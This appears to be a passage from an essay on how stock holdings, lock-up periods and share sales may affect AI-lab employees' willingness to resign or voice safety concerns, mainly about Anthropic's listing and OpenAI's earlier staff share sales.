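If such a vote did happen, it would be unusually good evidence of what staff believe, and their employer could learn more from it than from years of meetings in which everyone knows who said what. Suppose the trust nominates someone who wants slower releases, and electing this person would cut the share price by 10%. Dana would lose $4 million. But if her ballot has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the result, voting for the nominee costs her $4,000 on average, and she still has the full satisfaction of voting as she thinks right. If the ballot is secret, she also doesn't risk annoying her manager.

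Rijo notes that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. Employees who sell all their ordinary shares but stay at the company can probably still vote, and they would have less reason than anyone else to think about the share price.

### What earlier share sales suggest

OpenAI's employees have already had several chances to sell shares. If having cash makes staff more willing to challenge their employer, OpenAI's staff should have been more outspoken than Anthropic's by the autumn of 2026. Their campaign against Brockman's political donations succeeded within weeks of the August share sale. But they also had more to object to that year, including several incidents with OpenAI's own agents, and nobody has published figures on whether the people who sold shares were the ones who spoke up.

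*Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees sold shares privately to investors before the listing. But in the company-arranged sale earlier in 2026, staff sold less than they could have. Anyone who felt trapped by their equity could have sold some and lived on the proceeds for a few years. Those who kept their shares may already have felt free to leave, or may not have thought about it, but they don't seem to have been desperate to leave and held back only by a lack of cash.

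### What the end of the lock-up could reveal

A jump in resignations and public criticism after 17 May would not settle which view is right. It could mean that wealth has freed people, but the equity view also predicts it, since people who kept quiet to protect the share price would have less reason to stay quiet once they had sold.

The months before May offer better evidence of motive. An employee with $40 million in vested shares could sell a tenth of them at the listing. If tax took half of the $4 million, they would have $2 million left, enough to spend $200,000 a year for ten years. They would no longer need an employer, but $36 million of their wealth would still depend on the share price. Some of these people can be expected to resign or speak out during the winter if independence matters most to them, but to wait if the share price does. The lock-up lifts in stages, so if dissent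 depends on money, it would rise each time staff became free to sell more shares.

A count of resignations would be misleading, because listings make people leave for many reasons. Suppose 24 of 300 safety staff leave in a normal year and 48 leave in the year after the listing. If departures among the company's other engineers also double, the extra 24 are not evidence that safety staff left out of concern. There would be better evidence if the number leaving for lower-paid safety work rose from 3 to 15 while other engineers mostly left for start-ups.

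Outsiders won't see most of the sales. Directors and senior executives have to report their trades publicly, but ordinary safety researchers don't, and a donor-advised fund can keep its donors' names private. Campaign donations are easier to follow because American law requires federal campaigns to list the employer of anyone who gives more than $200. By the 2028 elections, anyone will be able to check whether Anthropic's newly rich staff are donating to candidates who favor stricter or looser AI rules.

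The motives of staff who make no visible change will be the hardest to interpret. Someone who sells all their shares and stays in the same job may have stopped worrying, or may think the job is where they can be most useful. Hubinger gave the second reason before he could sell his shares. If he gives it again after selling them, it will deserve more weight, because he would have much less money at stake. A colleague who kept every share and gave the same reason might be equally sincere, but would be harder to believe.

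The test also has a gap. Anthropic will keep making new grants, so almost everyone who stays will always have some unvested shares. Early employees come closest to having none, since their first grants have fully vested and their newer ones are small compared with what they already have. There are only a few hundred of them, and many joined out of concern about AI. If even they don't become more willing to object after they have sold, the idea that wealth frees people to speak up will look much weaker.
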